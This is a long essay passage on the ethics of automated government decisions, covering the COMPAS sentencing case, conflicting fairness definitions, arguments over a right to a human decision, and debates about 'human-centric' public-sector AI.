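In February 2013 a man in a stolen car fired a shotgun twice into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis was driving. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and to using the car without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a report on him, which included scores from COMPAS, a predictive model developed by Northpointe. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

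The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. According to the state supreme court's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), the sentences came to eleven years, six of them in confinement. *Algorithms and Autonomy* gives a total of sixteen and a half years, which does not match this record. The supreme court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores were not the determining factor, and it required written warnings about the model's secrecy, its possible racial bias and the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin.

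Rubel and colleagues call COMPAS moderately reliable, citing research by people associated with Northpointe that found it accurate in about 68% of cases. As the fraud example showed, such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people reoffend. Rubel and colleagues place more weight on whether defendants are responsible for the factors the system uses. The COMPAS questionnaire asks whether a defendant's parents separated, whether a parent or sibling was ever arrested and whether neighbourhood friends have been victims of crime. They think a system becomes harder to accept as it uses more factors outside a defendant's control, though they do not hold that a sentence may depend only on factors within it.

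This criticism may be weaker than it looks. Bradley, citing Northpointe's own guide, reports that the risk scores depend largely on criminal history and make limited use of factors such as substance abuse. A separate part of COMPAS assesses a person's need for housing, employment or treatment, and the family questions may matter mainly in that part. Loomis could check the report's 21 answers about his past, including the number of times police had arrested him, but he could not find out how much the family questions affected his risk scores because Northpointe treated the weight given to each answer as a trade secret.

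The stakes depended on how the court used the COMPAS score. A probation officer could use it to help decide whether an offender should get drug treatment, and the offender could easily endorse that. Using the same score as a reason to send the offender to prison is much harder to justify.

The judge later said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the scores. Rubel and colleagues accept that COMPAS may not have harmed him, but they argue that the court still wronged him by denying him an understanding of how it was evaluating him, which he could have used to make his case. The score may have affected the sentence despite the judge's later statement, which weakens the objection that it made no difference and so could not have wronged him. The judge had told Loomis in court that the score was one of the reasons, and people often misjudge what influenced them. It is hard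 to see how a defendant facing prison could endorse a principle that lets judges cite evidence that nobody in the courtroom can explain.

### Why two standards of fairness conflict

Loomis is White, and his complaint about unequal treatment concerned his sex. The court replied that including sex made the scores more accurate. Rubel and colleagues agree, because women reoffend less often than men and a model that ignored sex could overstate the risk women pose. The larger dispute about relative burden concerns race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe answered that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race.

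Both findings can be true because they rest on different definitions of fairness. Northpointe defended calibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. ProPublica applied classification parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* illustrates the conflict with SIMPLE COMPAS, an invented model that sorts 450 defendants into two risk groups.

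| | High risk | High risk who reoffend | Low risk | Low risk who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants (300) | 200 | 160 | 100 | 20 |
| White defendants (150) | 50 | 40 | 100 | 20 |

The model is calibrated, since 80% of high-risk defendants and 20% of low-risk defendants reoffend in both races. But among defendants who do not reoffend, the model labels 40 of 120 Black defendants (33%) and 10 of 90 White defendants (11%) as high risk. Rubel and colleagues divide these errors by all the defendants of each race, which gives 13% and 7% and matches ProPublica's ratio of two to one. The 33% and 11% rates are more relevant to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know how likely she is to be wrongly labeled high risk.

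A little algebra shows that the conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its high-risk members who reoffend, and *s* the share of its reoffenders whom the model labels high risk. The proportion of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk is then

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*.

The rate of wrongful labels is (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (160 / 180) ≈ 0.33 for Black defendants and (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (40 / 60) ≈ 0.11 for White defendants. Calibration keeps *v* the same for both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, *s* and the rate of wrongful labels cannot both be the same, unless the high-risk label is never wrong or the model never uses it.

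A court could equalise the rate of wrongful high-risk labels at 11% for both races by moving two-thirds of the high-risk Black defendants, chosen at random, into the low-risk group. However, 54% of Black defendants labelled low-risk would then reoffend, compared with 20% of White defendants with the same label, so a judge would need to know a defendant's race to interpret the label.

Which standard matters more depends partly on why the groups differ. Rubel and colleagues suppose that Black and White citizens use illegal drugs at similar rates but that police stop and search Black citizens more. In this scenario, SIMPLE COMPAS predicts arrests accurately and passes on the effects of discriminatory policing. They compare it with EVEN COMPAS, which is used where police do not discriminate. It misclassifies everyone at the rate SIMPLE COMPAS misclassifies Black defendants. White defendants are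 worse off under EVEN COMPAS and Black defendants are no better off, yet only SIMPLE COMPAS seems objectionable. They conclude that an unequal burden can be wrong in itself.

The comparison proves less than claimed, because it changes the police as well as the model. We may be objecting to the searches rather than to SIMPLE COMPAS. The claim that nobody could call SIMPLE COMPAS unreliable is also mistaken, because a court wants to know who will commit crimes, and a model that predicts who will be caught is unreliable for that purpose.

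### Testing the benefit agency

The hypothetical agency that screens 100,000 claims flags 4,900 honest people along with 1,600 fraudsters. If a flag leads only to a phone call, an honest claimant gives up a few minutes and helps protect a fund she relies on. Most claimants could reasonably endorse that, provided the caller asks for information without accusing anyone.

If the agency stops payment at once, 4,900 honest people lose their income while it investigates. If all payments are the same size, the agency owes about 75% of the money it withholds. The stakes are higher even though the model is just as accurate. The honest claimants also have a strong argument that a better option exists, because the agency could telephone claimants first and still catch most of the fraud.

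Suppose that, in that alternative, the calls clear 95% of the honest people and none of the fraudsters, and the agency suspends everyone who remains. It would stop 1,845 payments, of which 1,600 (87%) would be fraudulent. The other 245 people would be honest and would still need a quick way to restore their income, but they could much more easily accept a principle that allowed suspension on these terms.

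The calls would not remove the unequal burden on travelling families, who received 1,000 of the 4,900 mistaken flags. After the calls, 50 people from these families and 195 others would still wrongly lose their payments. That is 2.5% of honest travelling claimants and 0.2% of other honest claimants, so a travelling claimant would still be about 12 times as likely to be wrongly suspended. The calls themselves might also become hard to endorse if half of these families received one every year because of how they live. People can control how often they move house, but an agency should not treat moving as a fault. To address these problems, the agency would have to change the model or look for fraud in another way.

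### How much can the test settle?

The benefit example has an easy answer because a cheap alternative exists. Often an agency must choose between a reliable system that burdens one group and a less reliable one that burdens everybody equally, and the four criteria have no fixed weights. In 2020, Rubel and colleagues used three criteria and held that failing any one of them made a system morally problematic. That was too strict, since they also thought teachers could accept an unreliable system when little depended on it. The book adds relative burden as a fourth criterion and treats every criterion as relevant but none as decisive. This is more plausible, but it leaves the hardest comparisons to judgment.

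People will also disagree about those comparisons. A taxpayer worried about fraud and a claimant worried about her rent could both be reasonable and still choose different cut-off scores. The test depends on what people could endorse, not on what they would choose, so their disagreement does not make every cut-off fail, and several policies may pass. The test also depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. Rubel and colleagues admit that they have no informative general account of what it is reasonable to ask of people, since this varies from one field to another. The test is therefore more useful for ruling out a system such as Houston's than for finding the best one.

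Human decisions can also fail this test. The Dutch official who gave a student less money because she could sew penalised her for something irrelevant and burdened girls in particular. Bradley observes that the criminal justice system has often left questions about treatment and supervision to "a judge's intuition". If neither the judge nor the model passes, a test that forbids both doesn't help, because someone must still decide. Scanlon's approach avoids this problem by comparing the alternatives. A defendant who had to choose between an erratic judge and a moderately accurate score might reasonably endorse the score.

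Loomis did not face that choice, because the judge used the score alongside his own judgment. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) describes COMPAS as adding new complexity and opacity to judges' power. Unreliable human judgment is a good reason to use a tool that improves it, but the state still must show that its tool does.

Other critics accept the verdicts in *Algorithms and Autonomy* but reject the theory behind them. Their arguments include a familiar type of counterexample to theories based on agreement. In one example, a tyrant will kill everyone if the whole population ever accepts the same moral principle. Nobody could sensibly endorse a shared principle then, but giving a neighbour a lift would still be permissible. A defender can answer that the threat is a reason to avoid agreeing, not an objection to the principle itself. No benefits agency works under such conditions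 anyway, and a test can usefully guide public decisions without defining right and wrong.

The critics' other argument, that the four criteria can be defended without appealing to autonomy, is more damaging. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, already have reason to oppose high-stakes decisions based on unreliable scores. Virtue ethicists, who focus on good character, can object that a decent official would not fire an art teacher over other people's mathematics results. If the four criteria persuade all of them, autonomy seems to add little to the case for them. This would make the book's conclusions more secure, since they would no longer depend on a disputed moral theory.

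Loomis is the best case for keeping autonomy as a concern separate from outcomes. Even if the score did not change his sentence, Loomis could complain that the court gave him a reason he had no means of answering. In that case, a consequentialist could not point to any extra time in prison. She could object that using secret scores will generally lead to bad sentences, and she may be right, but that objection, unlike Loomis's, would disappear if the practice produced slightly better sentences on average.

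## Does anyone have a moral claim to a human decision?

Two neighbours with the same arthritis apply for the same disability benefit. An official reads the first neighbour's file and refuses her claim, while a program refuses the second neighbour's claim with no official involved. Both refusals are correct, both letters accurately explain which requirement the applicant failed to meet, and both neighbours may send in new evidence. Eric Loomis could complain that a court used a score he had no means of answering, but the second neighbour could object only that no human judged his case.

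People write or train every automated decision system, so humans always play some part in its decisions. The law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that a claim to a human decision only makes sense if it concerns timing, meaning that a person must exercise judgment after the system has classified the individual. A moral claim is also stronger than a good reason to employ officials, because the state wrongs anyone who has such a claim by withholding a human decision, even if automation makes the service cheaper for everybody. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) proposes a qualified right of this kind, which would forbid AI from making certain decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal against them.

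### Cases that nobody foresaw

The computer scientist Reuben Binns bases the claim on individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits and not by generalising from earlier ones. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The state owes each person a decision on the merits of their own case.
2. Some cases differ in an important way from every case that the designers foresaw or the training records contain.
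3. Only a decision-maker who can recognise such a difference, and judge how much it matters, can decide these cases on their merits.
4. People can do this and software cannot.
5. Nobody can tell in advance which cases are unusual, so a person should judge them all.

*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) makes the related complaint that predictive algorithms in courts draw their authority from patterns in a population, whereas the law has traditionally claimed to evaluate the particular person.

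Huq takes a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check using data gathered from the web wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into the result.

Huq replies that the law often settles in advance which facts count. Even excellent reasons for speeding are irrelevant under a limit of 50 miles per hour, though they might matter if the law only required people to drive reasonably. An official who applies a closed rule like the speed limit can do no more with an unforeseen fact than a program can. If the driver thinks the rule is unjust, his complaint is against the legislators.

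The claim that software cannot recognise an unforeseen difference is also weaker than it was. A rule-based program cannot take account of a carer's death if the form has no box for it, but a language model can process a claimant's letter that mentions it. The model may still give the death too much or too little weight.

Huq does find a weakness in statistical evidence when the state blames someone for a past act. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who looks at the screen and sees blue has evidence that depends on what it is showing. The owner is in another room and relies on the odds, so he would believe the screen was blue whatever it was showing. Punishing people on statistical evidence like the owner's does not deter them, because good behaviour does not change the evidence.

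Huq adds that deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's, but this seems to dismiss the individual's interest too quickly. A claimant accused of fraud because people with similar records committed it can object on her own behalf that her honesty could not have changed the evidence against her. However, her objection supports a demand for evidence about her own conduct, such as a payroll record, which a computer might be able to check.

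### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment even if machines become more accurate. They appeal to role-reversibility, the idea that anyone who judges others should be open to judgment in turn:

1. In a democracy, judging a fellow citizen should be part of citizens' rule over themselves.
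2. It is self-rule only if the people who judge could one day face judgment under the same law.
3. No machine can stand trial or go to prison.
4. Therefore machines should not judge people, however accurate they are.

Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that she might someday be in his place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They think this possibility of trading places is among the best reasons to keep juries, though they do not claim that anyone invented juries for it.

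The role-reversibility argument fits jurors better than it fits most officials. A citizen who decides asylum claims cannot need asylum in her own country, and a well-paid civil servant is unlikely ever to claim income support. If these officials can still decide such cases legitimately, then not every legitimate decision requires role-reversibility.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges in a democracy must meet the condition but treats it as a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. If its purpose is, for example, to restrain judges who might otherwise be cruel or favour their friends, a program without those motives might not need it.

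Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. Huq argues that mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it, so it cannot be the basis of a right. But a defendant who has no right to mercy may still have a claim to plead for it to someone who can show it, just as a job applicant has no right to the job but may have a right to fair consideration.

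### Reasons and someone to answer for them

The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) thinks the way someone reaches a decision can matter as well as the result, so he opens *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* with a passage about doctors from Plato's *Laws*. Doctors who are slaves rush between their patients, who are mostly slaves too, and prescribe treatment without explaining it. The doctor who treats free people listens to them, teaches them about the illness and prescribes nothing until they agree. Similarly, most of us would rather choose our own partner than accept a government data analyst's choice, even if we believed the analyst had better judgment.

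Tasioulas is arguing against writers who assess AI only by its output. The law professor Eugene Volokh, for example, would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as opinions by human judges. Tasioulas distinguishes conforming to a rule from complying with it. A car that has broken down conforms to the speed limit, but only a driver who takes the limit into account complies with it. His argument, which he develops for appeal judges and not for officials in general, can be reconstructed as follows:

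1. The rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's rational autonomy, which is their capacity to weigh reasons and act on their own conclusions.
2. A decision fully respects this capacity only if the decision-maker can justify it, can answer for it and stands in a reciprocal relationship with the person concerned.
3. AI systems do not have rational autonomy themselves, so they cannot meet all these conditions.
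4. Therefore something valuable is lost when AI replaces a judge, even if its decisions are correct.

In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas describes the last condition as the reciprocity and solidarity possible when one human judges another. Something valuable is therefore lost when the decision is automated, but Tasioulas says explicitly that these considerations do not rule out replacing judges in some contexts.

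Language models make the demand for justification harder to assess because they can produce fluent reasons for almost any result. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues that a judgment based on statistical correlations lacks the right rationale even when it reaches the right outcome. If a predictive score had led to the second neighbour's refusal and a language model had then written his letter, the letter might give a good reason that had played no part in the refusal. Officials also sometimes decide first and find their reasons afterwards, but a tribunal can question them about it.

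Nevada planned to use a language model in unemployment benefit appeals to cut the time needed for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes how the tool would analyse hearing transcripts and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee who agreed would sign the decision and could then answer for the outcome, but the reasoning might not be the referee's own. The article argues that humans should often state the reasons themselves.

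Huq points out that governments make many decisions without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court typically refuses to hear a case without explaining why, and legislators pass laws that change people's lives without justifying them to each person. Where the state does need reasons, he says, people supplied them earlier, when they chose what a system should measure and which records it should learn from. This is only a partial answer, because the designers' reasons explain why the agency uses the system, but the neighbour wants to know why his evidence was not enough. The agency can tell him exactly if the program follows fixed rules, but often can't if it uses a predictive model.

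Somebody can also answer for a system without deciding each case, as ministers answer for thousands of decisions they never saw. Explanation and answerability therefore do not always require a human decision, but reciprocity does. The legal scholar T. R. S. Allan argues that the law earns citizens' allegiance by letting them take part in its procedures as morally responsible equals. Huq does not find this argument compelling, though he admits that he may not have a complete response to it. Comparing error rates could not settle the disagreement.

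### Dignity before a machine

The dignity argument has two premises. The first is that the state must not treat a person as a mere object. Germany's Constitutional Court applied this principle in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down hijacked aircraft. The second is that a machine treats people as objects, because it processes their data without recognising them as persons. The conclusion is that a fully automated decision wrongs them whatever the result. The title of a study of how people perceive such decisions, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns and colleagues, 2018), expresses the complaint well.

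Shooting down passengers is very different from processing a form, and the premise about machines needs defending. A doctor does not insult a patient by ordering a blood test, even though the test does not recognise her as a person. An automated refusal is more troubling because it is an exercise of authority over someone, which brings the argument close to Tasioulas's point about reciprocity.

Huq objects that the word "dignity" is too vague to settle the question, since a 2011 survey found that US Supreme Court justices had used it in five senses. He also doubts that human officials protect dignity better than machines do. A claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and may dislike her. Welfare recipients already face stigma, and Huq suggests that some might find an automated system less humiliating, though he does not present this as a finding. If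 he is right, claimants who want to avoid an interview should be able to choose the automated system, but that would not justify imposing it on those who want a person to hear them.

Pope Leo XIV publicly endorsed the claim on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. His position allows AI to support even these grave decisions, as long as a person oversees them. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His endorsement does not show that the claim is right, but it may help the claim become law. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the ways advocates have justified new human rights, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the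 problem.

### Like cases, different judges

In a study of US asylum judges who received their cases at random, one judge had admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Tasioulas discusses, calls such unwanted variation noise. It can also affect a single judge, who may be harsher after his football team loses. Sunstein argues that the state should treat like cases alike, that people often fail to do so, and that an algorithm gives identical cases the same answer. An asylum seeker might therefore have more reason to demand an algorithm than a human judge. Sunstein and his co-authors do not go that far, and mostly recommend algorithms as an aid to human decisions.

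Huq adds evidence from criminal courts. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

Consistency is a limited ideal. An algorithm that rejected every asylum seeker would be perfectly consistent. Tasioulas also notes that a judge who departs from a rule for a good reason is not adding noise, because the reason makes the case different. An algorithm, by contrast, can treat people differently for irrelevant reasons. The hypothetical fraud-detection system always gave the same answer to the same record, but it treated honest travelling families differently from other honest claimants.

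Sunstein's premise is also doubtful for language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. An agency can turn off most of that randomness, but a model may still respond differently to two claimants who describe the same condition in different words.

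The exam did not test public decisions, and 73% of the wrong answers were due to visual perception. It also does not show that people are more consistent. Four people independently answered each of the 136 original questions retained, and all four were right on only 86 of them. These people did not get repeated tries or variants, so their results are not comparable with the models' 86%. A language model might still be far more consistent than the asylum judges, but an agency would have to measure this on its own cases. A program with fixed rules, by contrast, gives the same answer until someone changes the rules, and a predictive model usually does so until someone retrains it.

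### A right to a better machine

In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a highly effective predictive model to find defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Huq uses the case to show the harm a preference for human decisions can do. He suggests that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In his sense, a well-calibrated system meets common industry standards and does not rely on flawed training data, which is more than the calibration that Northpointe claimed for COMPAS. Huq leaves open exactly what such a system must do to satisfy requirements of due process, privacy and equality.

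On this account, Taylor's complaint is that the agency used a flawed system, not that it made a mistake about her. Every system makes mistakes, and criminal courts accept a few wrongful convictions when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt instead of certainty. Huq would rather spend money on audits, which can correct the same fault for everyone, than on individual reviews. He expects wealthier and better-educated people to ask for reviews more often, whether or not they deserve to win. He also cites studies in which officials who overrode algorithms made predictions less accurate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the idea as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

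Audits are a good way to find faults that affect many people, but a better system next year would not have given Taylor somewhere to live when she needed it. An agency that knows it will make mistakes owes the people affected a way to correct them. Huq is right that money is scarce, but individual reviews can also reveal the faults that auditors should look for.

More fundamentally, people may disagree about what makes a decision better. Cox (2026) answers arguments for better machine decisions by appealing to normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what someone ought to do. A court can check how often a model correctly predicts that defendants will miss their trials, but it cannot learn from past cases how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) likewise argue that the flaws of human decision-makers do not justify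 replacing them, because decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations.

Huq concedes much of this. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, and says few issues in public law involve only one goal. He treats this as a technical limit on machines, not as a right people hold, but in practice it would leave many decisions to humans. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed to secure accuracy or protect dignity, and recommends that the law foster human agency by other means.

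### From fishing licences to prison sentences

Someone renewing a fishing licence has no moral claim to a human decision. Her renewal depends only on whether she has paid the fee and whether a court has banned her from fishing, so an official would have nothing to judge and no reason to show mercy. A program can state the reason for a refusal as well as a person could, and it is less likely to favour a friend. She needs only a quick way to correct a wrong record. A taxi driver with an old conviction is in a different position if the law requires him to be a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence. Somebody has to judge whether the conviction still makes him unsuitable, and his livelihood depends on that judgment.

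Individual justice matters most in disability assessment. Illnesses vary from day to day and combine in ways that no form anticipates, and the law often uses open standards, such as whether a person can work reliably. The second neighbour seems to have lost little because his refusal was well explained and the example stipulated that it was correct. A real claimant can rarely be confident that a refusal is correct unless someone has considered what the program might have missed, so he has a good claim to a human judgment before the refusal takes effect.

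The agency need not do the same for claims it grants in full. Huq objects to reviewing only unfavourable decisions, because reviewers will approve some undeserving claims and leave less money for others. But that cost is usually spread across many people, while a wrongful refusal may leave one person unable to pay the rent. Most people could reasonably endorse a rule that protects more strongly against wrongful refusals. Claimants who would find a human assessment degrading should be free to decline it.

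Every argument for a human decision has some force in sentencing. A judge must decide how much blame an offender deserves, whether his remorse is genuine and what the punishment is for. Huq thinks machines cannot answer ethical questions of this kind. A sentence also condemns the offender on behalf of other citizens, and it is hard to see how a system that could never be guilty itself could do that for them. Consistency still matters, because nobody should spend an extra year in prison for having drawn a harsher judge. Guidelines can narrow the differences between judges while leaving them free to depart from the guidelines for a reason. The offender has a claim to a judge who weighs the case and can defend the sentence. The judge who sentenced Loomis met that claim only in part, because he cited a score that he could not explain.

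## Can AI used by government be human-centric?

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by promising that their AI will be human-centric. Such AI is meant to serve human values and rights and remain under human control, but people who use the term disagree about what this requires. Some critics think no government could keep the promise, and others think it is too vague for anyone to tell whether a government has kept it.

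### From usable products to public policy

The idea comes from product design, where the human is the person who operates the product. In the 1960s the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart studied how people and computers could work together, and later researchers tried to make software quicker to learn and easier to use without mistakes. *We're only human after all* (Ryan, 2024) cites an international standard that defines human-centred design as making interactive systems usable and useful by focusing on users' needs.

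The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman applied the idea to AI, calling for a "Second Copernican Revolution" that would put people, rather than algorithms, at the centre of its development. Ryan finds the comparison odd, since Copernicus usually gets the credit for removing humanity from the centre of the universe.

The phrase took on a wider meaning in policy. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, wrote that AI should work "in the service of humanity and the common good" and improve human welfare and freedom. *Human-centricity in AI governance* (Sigfrids and colleagues, 2023) also quotes the group's formal definition, under which a human-centric approach keeps human values central by ensuring respect for fundamental rights. The OECD made human-centred AI a core part of its principles in 2019 too, and Ryan reports that more than 50 countries have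 adopted them. The purposes of the EU's AI Act of 2024 include promoting the uptake of human-centric AI and improving how the internal market functions. In these documents the human is anyone whose welfare or rights a system might affect, including people who never use it.

The term "human-centric" now covers at least four aims: improving human welfare, protecting rights, keeping people in control of machines, and designing systems around their users. A system can achieve some of these and fail at others. If assessors find the form in Australia's aged-care tool quick and clear, the tool suits its users. The department can argue that the tool serves welfare by sharing limited funds consistently, and older people have a right to ask for a review. But the officials who approve the result cannot change the funding level, so they have little control. A minister and the Ombudsman could therefore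 agree on the facts but disagree about whether the tool is human-centric.

Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, finds that some researchers also use the phrase to mean comparing a machine's performance with a person's, or studying machines with the methods of psychology. Neither meaning helps an agency decide how to treat a claimant.

### High automation with high control

In many scales of automation, including the five-level one that Van Rooy uses, a machine can do more only if people control less. Shneiderman measures automation and human control separately, so a system can have high levels of both. The University of Maryland's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as technology that amplifies people's abilities while leaving them in meaningful control. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses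 the scene, decides when to shoot and deletes the bad pictures. Shneiderman accepts that some situations call for full computer or human control, and he warns against too much of either.

His claim holds for at least some government systems. If the law let Australian delegates replace a funding level, as the Ombudsman recommends, the aged-care program would still calculate every score automatically. Delegates lack this control because of a legal decision, not a technical requirement.

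The comparison with a camera is less helpful in a benefits office. Photographers have to live with their own pictures, but a benefits official uses the system to make decisions that the claimant has to live with. A system that gives the official excellent control may give the claimant none, so she also needs to be able to see her record, correct it and dispute the result. Shneiderman shows that automation does not rule out human control, but an agency still has to pay for the staff and time that control requires. Officials who are allowed to override a system may also do so too rarely or in the wrong cases.

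### Turning rights into requirements

A second reason for optimism is that an agency can translate rights into checkable requirements. For the hypothetical fraud-detection system, the right to a hearing might become a rule that payments continue until the claimant has seen the evidence and had ten working days to reply. The right to equal treatment might become a duty to measure and publish how often the system wrongly flags travelling families, and to withdraw the model if the rate exceeds a limit. Engineers can design the system to meet these rules, and auditors can test whether it does. The AI Act takes broadly this approach to systems it classes as high-risk, and its requirements for them include human oversight.

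Some requirements apply before anyone builds a system. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) draw on the social-science idea of validity, which concerns whether a measure captures what people take it to measure. They turn this idea into questions that developers should answer in writing when deciding whether a predictive tool is suitable. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes that anyone who offers decision support should justify it in a way that convinces the people they are advising, and should seek out as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. On this view, a vendor that hides its assumptions, as the developer of COMPAS did, fails the requirement to seek counterarguments even if judges are happy with the product.

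A right can be measured in more than one way, and the right itself does not settle which measure to use. Equal treatment could mean that scores are equally meaningful for every group or that error rates are equal across groups, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Officials could also complete the paperwork without changing the system. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan credits the AI Act with a comprehensive approach to accountability, but in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) he leaves open whether agencies and companies will respond with "compliance theater". Checkable requirements can rule out secret evidence and letters that people have no way to answer, but governments must still decide how much inequality to tolerate.

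### Citizens are more than users

Sigfrids and colleagues think policymakers borrowed human-centricity from user-centred design without adapting it to public governance. Designers who think of people as users ask whether they can operate a system easily, but a citizen may want to know why the agency bought it, which company profits, and whether it should exist. For example, a website might let a claimant finish her application in four minutes and then pass her answers to a fraud model she would have voted against.

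Sigfrids and colleagues' account of the borrowing is open to doubt, because the expert group defined human-centric AI by reference to rights, and they themselves warn against reading its guidelines as a continuation of user-centred design. Their other complaints fit the documents better. They argue that human rights are a necessary minimum, but that respecting them is not enough for people to flourish. They also find the term "human-centric" too ambiguous for officials to put into practice, which lets governments present what they were already doing as ethical.

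These complaints show that the term is vague and the policy too narrow, but not that human-centric AI is impossible. Sigfrids and colleagues want governments to consider communities and society as well as users, and to involve the people affected, so they evidently think a better version is possible. A government could remove much of the vagueness by saying which of the four aims it means. A narrow focus on rights also has some merit. A court can order an agency to restore a claimant's payments because it denied her a hearing, but it could not order the agency to make her flourish, and she may not want officials to decide what flourishing means for her.

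Erkkilä and Kostas, in *Human-centric AI*, examine how governance strategies, from Finland and Singapore to the EU, use the term "human-centric". The strategies present human-centricity as an alternative to "organization-centricity", in which services follow the structure of the bureaucracy. They find that governments then use the idea to justify fast, seamless services that cross the boundaries between agencies, and between agencies and private companies. Automation already makes it hard to say which parts of a decision a person made. Removing these boundaries makes it even harder to say who is accountable, and a clearer definition of human-centricity would not solve that problem.

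Suppose a woman loses her job and the state starts paying her a benefit automatically, using her employer's payroll data, the tax office's records and a contractor's eligibility software. This spares her from filling in forms. But if the payment is too low, the benefits office may blame the tax office's records, the tax office may blame her employer, and the contractor may say it only supplied the software.

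Human-centric AI is therefore unlikely where institutions share data and software without deciding who is responsible for the result. Legislators can correct this fault in the arrangements, for example by making the benefits office responsible for every payment, whoever supplied the data. Erkkilä and Kostas also base their argument on strategies, which show what governments intend but not how often claimants are passed from one office to another.

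### Which humans, and why only humans?

Ryan's objection concerns the word "human". He reviewed 20 academic papers on human-centred AI, drawing on *The Order of Things* by the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault argued that people have thought of "the human" as a special object of scientific study only since about the end of the eighteenth century, and that they may one day stop. Ryan argues that if advocates call some values more human than others, they need an account of human nature to support the ranking. Past accounts have often let powerful groups present their own values as humanity's and treat outsiders as less than human.

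He also thinks the advocates are arguing against a position that nobody holds. When he searched the web for supporters of "machine-centred" AI, he found only pages about human-centred AI. All AI developers are people who build for human purposes, so promising to put humans at the centre commits a company to very little.

A benefits agency can respect people's rights without a theory of human nature. It owes a claimant a hearing because the law entitles everyone in her position to one. The Reasonable Endorsement Test likewise depends on what the people subject to a system could accept, and does not rank their values by how human those values are. Ryan's point about the imaginary opponent is weaker in government, where the usual alternative to a system that serves claimants is one that suits the agency. Many officials would defend the latter on grounds of cost.

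Ryan sees a contradiction in asking for more human control to reduce bias, since the bias comes from human data, design and interpretation. But different people can check each other. An auditor may find an error that a programmer missed, though two people with the same prejudice may well overlook the same fault. Ryan traces the deeper cause to the habit of sorting people into categories. Every welfare system must sort people to decide whom to pay, and officials did this with paper files long before computers. His worry applies more strongly to predictive models, which can divide people by combinations of traits that no legislature discussed. His argument shows that declaring one side more human cannot settle a dispute about AI, but it gives no reason to think a government cannot protect the people it makes decisions about.

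*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt to call for a fuller picture of the human. It identifies five assumptions in prominent writing on human-centered AI. Roughly, these are that people are alike everywhere (universalism), separate individuals (individualism), users of tools (instrumentalism), sets of mental capacities (psychologism) and set apart from other beings (exceptionalism). Arendt saw human life as essentially political, something people lead by speaking and acting with others who differ from them.

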